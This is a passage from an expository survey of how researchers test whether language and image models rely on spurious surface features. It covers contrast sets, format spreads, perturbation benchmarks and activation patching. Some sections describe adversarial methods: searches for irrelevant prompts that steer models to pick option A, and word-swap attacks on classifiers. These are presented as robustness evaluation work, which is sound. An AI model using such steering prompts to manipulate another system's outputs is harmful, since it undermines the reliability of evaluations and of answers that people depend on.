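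For smaller doses, Mateos Salles and colleagues compare accuracy on a test set where the token still accompanies its class with accuracy on a clean one. When one token was added to half of one class's examples, the gap for one model on film reviews was about 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the kind of token and the size of the LoRA adapter. When the added tokens amounted to a tenth of each affected review's length, the gap was 4 to 12 points for the same model and reached 20 for a smaller one.

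This measure can understate reliance because a model that already classifies 95% of clean reviews correctly cannot gain more than 5 points from a token that reveals the answer. The gap of less than one point for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model may therefore mean that the model did not use the tokens, or only that it had few errors left for them to correct. The test with the token in every review does not have this limit, because in that test the token and the text often indicate different answers.

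Larger models and longer training did not reliably remove the gap. A model with 24 billion parameters had a gap of 12.3 points. Raising the number of training steps from 500 to 30,000 cut one small model's gap from 20.1 points to 5.3 but did not close it. Gaps of 1.5 to 14.8 points also remained when Mateos Salles and colleagues updated all the weights of five models instead of using LoRA. All of these experiments concern classification, so they do not show how a stray token would affect a model that writes free text.

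### Evidence from inside a model

In the experiments described so far, researchers inferred reliance from models' outputs. Mateos Salles and colleagues also looked inside a model and found that its attention, the weighting it gives to different tokens, was more concentrated when a review contained the added tokens. But the examples they print compare two different reviews, and the one with the tokens is shorter, which by itself tends to make attention more concentrated. To find out whether something inside a model causes a change of answer, a researcher has to alter that one thing and keep everything else the same.

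In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) collected 158 answer flips from MedGemma 4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. In each flip, the model answered a yes-or-no question about a chest X-ray one way and a paraphrase of the question the other way.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal state into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers also call these components features, though they are parts of the model's internal state, not properties of the input. One of them, number 3818 in the 17th of the model's 34 layers, often changed a lot between a question and its paraphrase. It was strongly active for formal questions and weakly active for casual ones. Its value was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?"

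The method for testing such a component is called activation patching. Sadanandan and Behzadan recorded its value for the original question and for the paraphrase. They then ran the paraphrase again and removed the difference at layer 17:

patched state = paraphrase state − (change in the component) × (the component's direction)

The rest of the internal state stayed unchanged, and the model continued from there to an answer. The outcome measure was the answer margin, the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". Recovery is the share of the paraphrase's effect on this margin that the patch undoes.

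On average the patch recovered 44.8% of the margin, and in 23 of the 158 cases (15%) it reversed the flip. Whether a given recovery reverses the flip depends on the margins before and after paraphrasing. As a hypothetical example, suppose the margin is +2 for the original question and −1 for the paraphrase, a shift of 3. Recovering 45% of that shift adds 1.35 and brings the margin to +0.35, so the answer is "yes" again. If the margin had gone from +1 to −2, the same recovery would bring it only to −0.65, and the answer would still be "no".

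Recovery also varied widely around the average, from above 50% in 62 cases to below 25% in 43. The component had changed by an average of 82 units in the low-recovery cases, compared with 241 in the high-recovery cases.

As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan patched 158 cases where the paraphrase had not changed the answer. The margin moved by 0.03 on average, compared with 1.31 in the flip cases. This is reassuring, but they do not report how much component 3818 had changed in the control cases. The patch removes only that change, so if the component had barely changed, the patch could not have had much effect. A stricter control would use unflipped cases in which the component had changed as much as it did in the flip cases.

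As a second control, the researchers tested whether any interference at this layer would have the same effect. They set component 3818 to zero for every question, whatever its wording. The share of questions with at least one flip fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Zeroing an unrelated component of similar average strength left the flip rate almost unchanged at 15.4%. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, zeroing component 3818 lowered the flip rate from 42.4% to 33.8%, so the effect also occurs outside the cases in which they found it.

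Together, these results are good evidence that the component helps cause flips in this model. They do not show that it accounts for 45% of all paraphrase sensitivity, because causes inside a network can overlap, and four other components each lowered the flip rate by at least 18%. The patch also pushes the model back towards its first answer, whether or not that answer was right, so a recovered margin does not necessarily mean a better answer.

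It is less certain that the component represents formality. Sadanandan and Behzadan propose that formal wording makes the model more cautious and so more likely to answer "no". But in one of their examples, the model's answer changes from "no" to "yes" when "Does this show atelectasis?" becomes "Is there evidence of lung collapse?", which contains the phrase they class as formal. They also treat "collapsed lung" as a paraphrase of pneumothorax, a different condition from atelectasis, so some answers may have changed because the rewording changed the question.

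### Which features are worth testing

Testers cannot try every feature, but these mechanisms suggest starting with those that occur often in the training data and strongly predict the label when they do. Mateos Salles and colleagues measure how strongly a token predicts the label by conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once the token is known to be present. With two equally common labels, it is 1 bit for a token unrelated to the label, about 0.29 bits for one that appears with the same label 95% of the time, and 0 for one that always does. In four ordinary datasets, they found few or no frequent tokens with low conditional entropy. This is compatible with Gardner and colleagues' finding that a great many words in SNLI are significantly associated with a label, because even a weak association is statistically significant in a large dataset.

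A low value alone does not make a token spurious. But if strong single-word clues are rare in clean data, patterns that come from how a dataset was assembled deserve more attention. These include fixed templates, leftover markup and a house style for each type of task. The same reasoning applies to function names in coding tasks and to benchmark problems that a model may have memorised whole.

Whether a model relies on a feature also depends on how easily it can learn that feature. If the intended answer takes several steps of reasoning but a familiar phrase predicts it directly, it is worth testing whether the model relies on the phrase, even if the pattern has many exceptions.

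PSF-Med suggests that medical image models rely on how a question is framed. Changes such as "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" flipped 28.4% of MedGemma 4B's answers, compared with 7.2% for replacing a word with a synonym. Zeroing component 3818 reduced the first rate by 38% and the second by 19%, so the two kinds of flip probably have partly different causes.

The whole text of the question can also be a shortcut if it lets a model answer without the image. MedGemma 27B flipped its answer on only 9.4% of questions about whether a finding was present, compared with 18.2% for the 4B model. But it gave the same answer to 85.0% of them when a blank picture replaced the X-ray, compared with 66.4% for the smaller model. Some of the larger model's steadiness may therefore be excess invariance.

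A list of suspect features for one model may be of little use for another. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared which questions caused flips in different models and found an average correlation of only 0.07 between pairs of models.

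## Building a test for reliance on a surface feature

To test whether a model relies on a feature, a researcher has to build a set of inputs. The researcher chooses which property to edit, whether the edit should change the correct answer, how many versions of each item to make, and what to keep the same across versions. These choices determine which errors the test can catch.

### Choosing the feature and what to hold fixed

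A feature is easiest to test when an edit can change it and little else. Casual style is a poor choice because making a question casual usually changes its vocabulary, length and punctuation at once, and any of these could affect the answer. The use of contractions is easier to isolate, but testing it reveals less about how the model treats casual users. To test a broad feature like casual style, a tester can edit its parts separately and then together.

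Everything else in the prompt should stay the same across the versions of an item, including the instructions, the answer format and any worked examples placed before the question. Both the choice and the order of examples can affect the answer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept both the same when they studied formatting in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*.

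If a test fixes a surface feature at one value, its result may hold only for that value. Sclar and colleagues found that a format that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two accuracy points, switching to another format gave the other model a lead of at least two points 14% of the time. Using the same format for every model therefore doesn't ensure a fair comparison. It is safer to use several formats across the test and keep the format constant within each item.

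### Invariance and directional tests

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted methods from software testing into a procedure called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers, such as "I didn't love the food" for negative sentiment.
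- An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the output unchanged, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional test makes an edit that should move the output in a stated direction. Adding "You are lame." to such a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

Templates can generate many test sentences. For example, "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" gives 1,000 sentences with ten entries for each slot. Varying the entries guards against a test that happens to use only the forms of negation a model can handle.

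When Ribeiro and colleagues tested Google's commercial sentiment service in 2019, it failed 76.4% of the cases from this negation template. Swapping one location for another changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases, and adding a negative phrase raised its sentiment score by more than 0.1 in 34.6%.

Invariance and directional tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so they work on unlabelled text. But a model can pass an invariance test by being wrong in the same way before and after an edit.

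A model can also pass a loosely worded directional test by ignoring the change to the input. The negative-phrase test counts a failure only if the sentiment rises. A fine-tuned BERT model never failed it, but it could have done so by either understanding the added insult or ignoring it. A test is stricter if it specifies what the new answer should be. For a task about whether two questions are duplicates, Ribeiro and colleagues changed a person's name in only one of the questions, so the correct answer became "not duplicates". BERT failed 35.1% of these cases and RoBERTa 30.1%.

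### Why some answers have to change

A test suite made only of task-preserving edits favours models that use less of the input, because fewer edits can change their answers. A program that answers "positive" to every review passes every invariance test, and its accuracy doesn't fall when someone adds typos, so a ranking by smallest drop would put it first. The same bias affects real models in a milder form.

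Contrast sets deal with this by including edits that do change the correct answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to items from existing test sets, usually so that the label changed. For example, "Two similarly-colored and similarly-posed chow dogs are face to face" is true of one pair of photographs but becomes false when "chow dogs" is changed to "cats". The edited sentence keeps almost all of the original's surface clues, so a model that relies on them will tend to give the same answer.

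The main measure is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets, and the table shows a strong model of the time's scores on four of them, in per cent.

| Dataset and task | Original items | Edited items | Whole sets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
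| NLVR2: whether a sentence is true of two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP: questions about numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| English parsing: what a prepositional phrase attaches to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Scores fall in the last column partly because consistency requires a model to get every item in a set right. An NLVR2 set has about three items, counting the original. If a model's errors were independent, it would get all three right about 0.764 × 0.611 × 0.611 = 28.5% of the time, close to the observed 30.1%. Consistency scores for sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

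The parsing result is more revealing. Each set has two sentences, and if errors on them were unrelated, the parser would get both right in about 0.647 × 0.460 = 29.8% of sets. It got both right in only 17.3%. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". A parser that relies only on the words "demanded talks with" gives the same answer both times and gets exactly one right. The low score suggests that this parser usually relied on shared words in this way.

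To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers tested one another on items from four of the datasets. On the film reviews, they scored 94.3% before the edits and 93.9% after. On Quoref, a reading test, their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so added difficulty may explain some of the model's 15-point drop there.

Most edits took an expert one to three minutes, which comes to 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items, though parsing items took about 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, because this biases the set towards that model's quirks. They also note that contrast sets can reveal a fault but cannot prove there is none, because experts write only a few of the possible edits.

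### Sampling equivalent formats

Some features have many values that leave the task unchanged, and no obvious one to test. For example, a prompt can read "Passage: … Answer: …" or "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …", with a space, a line break or a pair of bars between the fields. Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a tool that estimates how much accuracy varies across such choices.

The test starts with a grammar for prompt formats. A basic field consists of a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (": ") and a place for the text. A format joins several fields with a chosen spacing, and can number the items in a list with letters, digits or Roman numerals. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, so only capitalization, separators, spacing and numbering can differ. Extra rules exclude layouts that no ordinary user would write.

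For formats p₁ to pₙ, with m(pᵢ) as the model's accuracy under format pᵢ, the spread is

spread = max m(pᵢ) − min m(pᵢ)

Measuring this directly with 320 formats and 2,500 test items takes 800,000 answers. To reduce that number, FormatSpread treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each format is a machine, and each correct answer is a payout.

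1. For every format, keep a probability distribution over its possible accuracy.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution and select the format with the highest draw.
3. Run that format on a small batch of items it has not yet met, such as 20, and update its distribution with the number of right and wrong answers.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone.
5. Spend the other half in the same way on the format with the lowest draw, keeping all the counts so far.

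A format that gets 5 of its first 20 items right will seldom produce the highest draw, so the search for the best format rarely tests it, but it is a leading candidate in the search for the worst. With 51,200 answers, this method came within one point of the true spread, compared with four points when the answers were divided equally among the formats.

A simpler search would start from one format and keep making small changes that improve accuracy, but that works only if similar formats have similar accuracy. Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row to many formats and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, which is the rate expected if the three scores (before, between and after the changes) were in random order.

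The paper's best-known result, a spread of 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, is the largest reported for that model. With ten formats per task, the median spread across tasks, models and numbers of worked examples was 7.5 points. Across 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. These are historical figures for models from 2023, and the scoring method can also affect the spread.

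A spread also depends on how many formats the tester tries, because an extra format can widen the range but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. A published spread is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many formats were tested.

### Generated rewording and the split of variance

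A grammar can vary punctuation but can't rephrase a question, so most recent suites use programs or language models to do the rephrasing, then check that the correct answer hasn't changed.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies four families of edit to eight benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice. The families are word-level changes such as typos and split words, padding with characters such as quotation marks or line breaks, added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrases by GPT-4o. For each family, the table shows how many points accuracy fell from the unedited prompt to the most harmful edit, averaged over the multiple-choice benchmarks.

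| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure describes the most harmful edit in a family, so a typical edit does less damage. The low paraphrase figures are weak evidence that the models can handle rewording by people. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may standardise a question as it paraphrases it, which could make the question easier.

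Single edits changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Pairs of edits could lower accuracy much more than either edit alone. Some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 45%.

Brittlebench also separates the effect of difficult questions from the effect of wording. Let Y be 1 if the model answers an item correctly under some version of the prompt and 0 if it does not. The total variance of Y splits into two parts:

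Var(Y) = variance of the items' average scores + average variance within an item

The first part is large when some items are reliably easy and others reliably hard, and the second is large when the model answers the same item correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. Brittleness is the second part divided by the total.

Suppose that four items each have four versions, and the model gets 4, 0, 2 and 3 versions right. The overall accuracy p is 9/16, so the total variance, p(1 − p), is 0.246. The variances within the items are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.1875, with an average of 0.109. The brittleness score is 0.109/0.246, or 44%.

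By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. This is a share of variance, and the share of answers that change can be much smaller. A model that gets 98 of 100 items right under every wording and the other two right half the time has a total variance of 0.0099 and a within-item variance of 0.005. Its brittleness score is therefore 51%, although its results on 98 items never change. The score can rise simply because there are few items left that the model reliably gets wrong. Romanou and colleagues similarly attribute the high brittleness scores of two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, to a saturation effect.

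The within-item part also includes chance variation. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat this part as an upper limit on the effect of wording. A model that always gives the same answer has a brittleness score of zero, because it gets each item either always right or always wrong.

Kunievsky and Evans (2026) address both problems in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*. They require a model to respond alike to prompts with the same purpose and differently to prompts with different purposes, so a model that ignores its input fails. They reword a prompt by translating it through several very different languages and back into English. They then divide the variation in responses into the parts due to purpose, phrasing, and randomness between runs of the same prompt. They measure consistency, not truth, so a model can do well with answers that are consistently out of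 date.

### Counting adaptation as success

A test suite that includes both edits that should change the answer and edits that should not needs a score that counts a changed answer as right for the first kind and wrong for the second. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used such a score for 17 kinds of edit, including misspelling, negation and Singaporean English. GPT-4o wrote the edits, a filter removed those that changed too many characters, and people checked the rest and updated the correct answers. This left about 100 edited items for each kind of edit on each task.

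For each of N items, let oᵢ be 1 if the model is right about the original and 0 if it is wrong, and let mᵢ be the same for the edited version. The score is

U = (100/N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

U is the percentage of cases in which the model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When "fewer" replaces "more" in the marble problem, a model that changes its answer from 11 to 5 is right both times and adds nothing to U, while one that repeats 11 adds one flip. A model that is wrong both times also adds nothing, so U must be reported with accuracy.

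On grade-school mathematics, negation was by far the most damaging edit, flipping correctness on 12.8% of items on average across five models. No other kind of edit exceeded 4.0%, and misspelling reached only 0.8%. Some negations change the answer, and Otmakhova and colleagues report that models failed to account for the changed premise, which is excess invariance. With 100 items, a single model's score of 15% has a margin of error of about seven points, so small differences between models mean little.

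The results for typos in FLUKE and Brittlebench seem to conflict. Typos did little harm in FLUKE's mathematics problems but were among the most harmful edits in Brittlebench. However, the tasks and the size of the edits differ. FLUKE keeps its changes minimal, while Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added typos to a prompt.

### Grading edits by severity

If the size of an edit matters this much, a test can vary it deliberately. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applies seven families of edit to 100 school mathematics problems, at five levels of severity. Six families, including paraphrase, noise, irrelevant context and conflicting instructions, should leave the answer unchanged. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should decline to answer or point out the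 flaw.

A language model wrote the edits, but a request for a level-3 paraphrase may produce a level-2 one. For most families, Golsefid therefore assigned the level by measuring the text afterwards:

severity = 1 − 2M/T

The severity of an edit is 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the original and edited texts. If the original has 100 characters, the edited version has 120, and 88 of them match, the severity is 1 − 176/220, or 0.2. Each edit then had to pass automatic checks on its numbers and meaning. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed.

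The framework summarises each family of edits by its collapse point, the lowest level at which a model's accuracy drops below 80% of its score on the unedited problems. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98% on those, so its threshold was about 78%. Among the answer-preserving edits, it collapsed only under conflicting instructions, at level 5. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at level 1 on problems with irrelevant sentences, and the small phi4-mini collapsed at level 2 on problems with noise.

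A single curve for all seven families would give a different impression. Overall, o4-mini fell from 98% to 65% at level 5, and much of that drop came from unanswerable questions with an impossible premise, which that level includes. The three commercial models flagged only 7 to 8% of these questions and usually calculated an answer instead. Failing to flag an impossible premise is a real fault, but it is different from sensitivity to heavy rewording.

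Character counts are easy to reproduce, but they measure how much the text changed, not how much the change matters. Swapping two sentences in the marble problem moves many characters without changing the answer, while replacing "more" with "fewer" changes the answer by altering only a few. Level 3 also doesn't mean the same amount of change for a paraphrase as for a typo, because each family has its own cut-off points.

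### Searching for the worst case

The designs so far mostly try edits that an ordinary user might make, but a tester can also search for the prompt with the largest effect. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for instructions unrelated to a task that still change how a model performs on it. A language model wrote 24 candidates based on themes such as personas, rituals and tones of voice. A filter rejected any that contained words related to the task, such as "equation" for mathematics. The five with the best scores became the starting point for 24 new ones, and the researchers repeated this step three times. They chose the winner on a validation set and measured it on separate test items. The separate test matters because the best of nearly 100 candidates will look better than it is on the items used to select it.

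For Qwen3.5-27B, the winning prompts averaged 73.2% across seven benchmarks, against 68.0% for a task-aware prompt optimiser and 59.8% for the standard instruction to think step by step. The main comparison does not include an empty prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the irrelevant text and how much from avoiding a less suitable instruction.

Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that made models choose option A whatever the question. On OpenBookQA, a science test, one such prompt made Llama-3.2-1B choose A 81.5% of the time, compared with 35.2% for the direct instruction "Always pick the first answer". These prompts drew on themes of being first, so they were related to the behaviour the researchers wanted, though not to the science questions. Other searches failed. For example, a direct instruction made Qwen3.5-27B answer 65.7% of mathematics problems with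 a prime number, but the best indirect prompt did so for only 15.4%.

The effective prompts were also highly specific to the task they were found on. With OLMo-3-7B, a prompt found on school mathematics gave 89.7% on that task, while a prompt found on medical questions gave 14.2% on the same mathematics. Gibberish worked about as well as readable text for raising accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but not for steering models to option A.

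A search of this kind tests whether any prompt has a given effect. That is the right test if an attacker may choose the wording, or if one bad failure would be unacceptable. It doesn't show how often ordinary users will run into trouble, because they don't test nearly a hundred prompts and keep the best. To estimate that, the tester needs to average the results over a sample of typical wordings.

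The two can be far apart even when nothing is unusual about the model. Suppose its accuracy varies from one wording to the next along a bell curve, with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of two points. The average stays at 80% however many wordings a tester tries, but the expected worst result keeps falling:

| Wordings tried | Expected lowest accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9% |
| 100 | 75.0% |
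| 1,000 | 73.5% |

Anyone reporting a worst-case figure should therefore state the number of attempts, the search method, and whether "worst" means the single wording with the lowest overall accuracy or the worst wording for each question. Suppose a test has 100 questions and ten wordings, and each wording makes the model miss a different ten questions. Accuracy is 90% under every wording, but the model gets no question right under all ten, so its worst-case accuracy is 90% by the first definition and 0% by the second.

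### A worked plan

A hypothetical test could check whether a model treats the word "more" as a signal to add and "fewer" as a signal to subtract. This shortcut often works in school problems, but it can fail because the right operation depends on whose number the problem gives. Each item in the test has five versions.

| Version | Text | Correct answer | Answer from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
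| Original | "Tom has 8 marbles. Ana has 3 more marbles than Tom. How many marbles does Ana have?" | 11 | 11 |
| Word changed | "Tom has 8 marbles. Tom has 3 fewer marbles than Ana. How many marbles does Ana have?" | 11 | 5 |
| Answer changed | "Ana has 8 marbles. Ana has 3 more marbles than Tom. How many marbles does Tom have?" | 5 | 11 |
| Both changed | "Ana has 8 marbles. Tom has 3 fewer marbles than Ana. How many marbles does Tom have?" | 5 | 5 |
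| Harmless rewording | "Tom owns 8 marbles. Ana owns 3 more marbles than Tom. How many marbles does Ana own?" | 11 | 11 |

A model that always adds would answer 11 every time, so it would pass the word-changed version and fail the two whose answer is 5. A model that uses the shortcut would fail only the word-changed and answer-changed versions. Those two are also harder for people to follow, so errors on them are not enough to show that a model uses the shortcut. The tester should also record each answer and check whether the shortcut would produce it.

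- **Pilot:** 40 items, which do not enter the main test. If the model solves every version, as a strong model probably will here, the tester puts the same comparison inside longer problems until it makes some mistakes.
- **Items:** 400, with different names, objects and numbers. Adding and subtracting must give different answers, and neither may equal a number already in the problem.
- **Formats:** ten equivalent ones, with 40 items each. All five versions of an item use the same format.
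- **Repeats:** five runs of every version, in random order, with the same model version and settings. This makes 400 × 5 × 5 = 10,000 answers.
- **Main comparison:** how often the word-changed version alters the answer, minus how often the harmless rewording does.

The number of items needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose the word change alters 10% of answers, the harmless rewording alters 5%, and no item is affected by both. With one run per version, the 95% margin of error on this five-point difference is about 5.3 points for 200 items, so the difference could be due to chance. For 400 items, the margin is about 3.8 points. Repeated runs reduce the random variation within each item, but they can't replace more items, because running the same problem five times gives no information about other problems.

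Before the main run, the tester writes down what result would count as reliance on the shortcut. For this plan, the criteria might be that the difference's margin of error excludes zero and that most of the wrong answers on both the word-changed and the answer-changed versions match the shortcut's prediction.

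## Checking whether the edit changed the task

An edit may not affect the correct answer in the way the test plan specifies. Suppose a program shortens the marble problem, in which Tom has 8 marbles and Ana has 3 more than Tom. If the second sentence becomes "Ana has 3 marbles", the answer changes from 11 to 3. If it becomes "Ana has 3 more marbles", a reader could defend either number. If the program drops the 8, the problem has no answer. A model that stops answering 11 may be reading all three versions correctly, but a test that still scores 11 as the correct answer will count three failures. An added clause in a mathematics problem can cause the same mismatch, as can a paraphrase that changes the clinical meaning of a medical question.

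An edit can preserve a text's meaning and still change the correct answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that sorts passages into modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. Conversely, a few badly chosen words can change the meaning of a news story that is still plainly about sport. To check that an edit preserves the task, a tester therefore needs people to answer the edited question as well as judge its wording.

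### Images that change class within a "safe" distance

The clearest demonstration of the problem uses pictures of handwritten digits. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied models built to keep their answer when someone alters an image slightly. The builders of such a model must define "slightly", usually by limiting how many pixels may change or how much each pixel's brightness may change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.4 lets every pixel become lighter or darker by up to 0.4. The builders assume that no edit within the limit changes the digit a person sees.

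Tramèr and colleagues looked for edits that break this assumption. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model go wrong. The familiar kind exploits brittleness. Invariance-based adversarial examples instead exploit excess invariance, meaning that the model keeps its answer even though the edit has changed the correct one.

To make these examples, a program searched the training images for the picture of a different digit that was most similar to a test image, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changed the test image to resemble that picture as closely as the limit allowed. When the limit was on the number of pixels changed, the program copied over only some clusters of differing pixels, and a typical successful edit changed about 25 pixels. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand.

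Forty people then labelled a mixture of edited and untouched digits. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

| Edit | Images in which people saw a new digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels, by program | 55% |
| Every pixel within 0.3, by program | 21% |
| Every pixel within 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel within 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Every pixel within 0.4, by hand | 88% |

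A mathematical proof guarantees that one model gives the original label for at least 87% of test images after any change within the 0.4 limit. On the 100 images that the program edited within that limit, the model gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people on 12%. A model that never changed its answer would agree with people about as often, because people saw a new digit in 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-edited ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model will keep the original label, which is wrong for many of these images.

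Other robust models had the same fault. On images where changing a few pixels had produced a new digit, a model with no special training agreed with people 80% of the time, while five robust models agreed between 27% and 58%. Some of those five were designed for other kinds of edit, so their low scores do not contradict their designers' claims. The scores still show that greater stability can make a model less accurate when the correct answer changes.

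### Why a fixed distance causes the error

For a given image, let ε* be the size of the smallest edit that turns it into a different digit. Some edits larger than ε* leave the digit the same, such as moving it slightly to one side, which changes many pixels a great deal. A model trained to be stable only up to ε* may therefore still fail when the digit moves. Training for stability beyond ε* would require the model to give the wrong answer to the small edit that changed the digit, so no single limit prevents both errors.

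A better measure of distance would solve this if it always placed images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as recognising the digits, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled one. Character counts have the same weakness as a measure of distance between texts.

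A model can be too stable and still do well on ordinary test images, as a simplified version of an example in the paper shows. Each input consists of two numbers. The first is +½ or −½, and its sign is the correct label. The second is +1 or −1 and normally has almost nothing to do with the label, but in a tidied-up dataset it matches the label 95% of the time. A model that uses only the second number scores 95% and keeps its answer under any change smaller than 1. But moving the first number by slightly more than ½ reverses the correct label, and the model still gives its old answer. The model looks both accurate and robust because the dataset contains few cases in which the two numbers have opposite signs.

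*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or white, with the dividing line at half brightness. Most small changes in brightness have no effect on it. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes just below half brightness, a person will see a 4, while the classifier's output will stay the same because its first step erases the strokes.

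They also built a case in which two kinds of test find different faults. The task is to tell whether a point lies on an inner or an outer sphere in 500 dimensions, but the model receives only 490 of them. It classifies ordinary test points almost perfectly. Moving a point around the outer sphere so that more of its distance from the centre lies in the 10 hidden dimensions makes the model classify it as an inner point. This is brittleness, because the point is still on the outer sphere. Moving an inner point to the outer sphere by changing only the hidden dimensions leaves the model's answer the same, which is excess invariance.

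### Audits of automatic word swaps

Around 2020, researchers often tested text classifiers with programs that replaced words with supposed synonyms until the classifier changed its answer. The programs used filters meant to block replacements that changed the text's meaning. Those classifiers are now obsolete, but the tests are still the best record of how such filters fail.

Morris and colleagues examined two of these attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. One film review praised the makers of "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative. This counted as a successful attack, though many human readers would also call the edited review negative.

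People rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the edits preserved the meaning. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set as the standard. A grammar checker found more errors after the edit than before in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

The researchers then tightened TextFooler's filters. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, on a scale where 1 means identical, and made a similar change for whole sentences. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate across five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Some of this drop came from the stricter filters rejecting good synonyms as well as invalid edits. But the original success rates still overstated how often harmless edits could fool these classifiers.

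Loose filters had also distorted comparisons between attacks. When Morris and colleagues tested the search methods of GeneticAttack and TextFooler with the same filters, GeneticAttack's did slightly better, succeeding on 12.0% of film-review sentences against 10.6%. TextFooler's higher published success rate had suggested that its search method was better.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the problem to the choice of replacement words. The PWWS attack took synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups them by sense, but ignored which sense a word had in the sentence. It could therefore replace "recommend" with "urge" in "I highly recommend it". Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in news stories, about 20% became synonyms in the right sense and 75% in a different sense. These shares are approximate because a program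 decided which sense each word had. They also don't measure how often the correct answer changed. The classifier sorted the stories by topic, and a few odd words need not change a story's topic.

Other attacks use a language model to suggest words that could fill the original word's place. Out of 30 suggestions, an average of only 0.08 were synonyms in the right sense. Some were antonyms, because words with opposite meanings often fit the same gap. Chiang and Lee found that automatic filters missed many of the bad replacements. For example, the grammar checker that Morris and colleagues had used missed most wrong verb forms.

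Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, checked a larger collection of attacks on five language tasks by having five crowd workers label each edited item. An item stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them gave it the original label.

The paper's abstract reports that around 90% of the attacks' examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but people rejected a much smaller share. Automatic filters had already removed 60 to 80% of the examples for failing to fool two other models or altering too many words. Of the rest, about 30 to 40% were dropped because the crowd workers disagreed, and another 20 to 30% because the label had changed. If both percentages are of the examples that passed the filters, people rejected 50 to 70% of what they saw.

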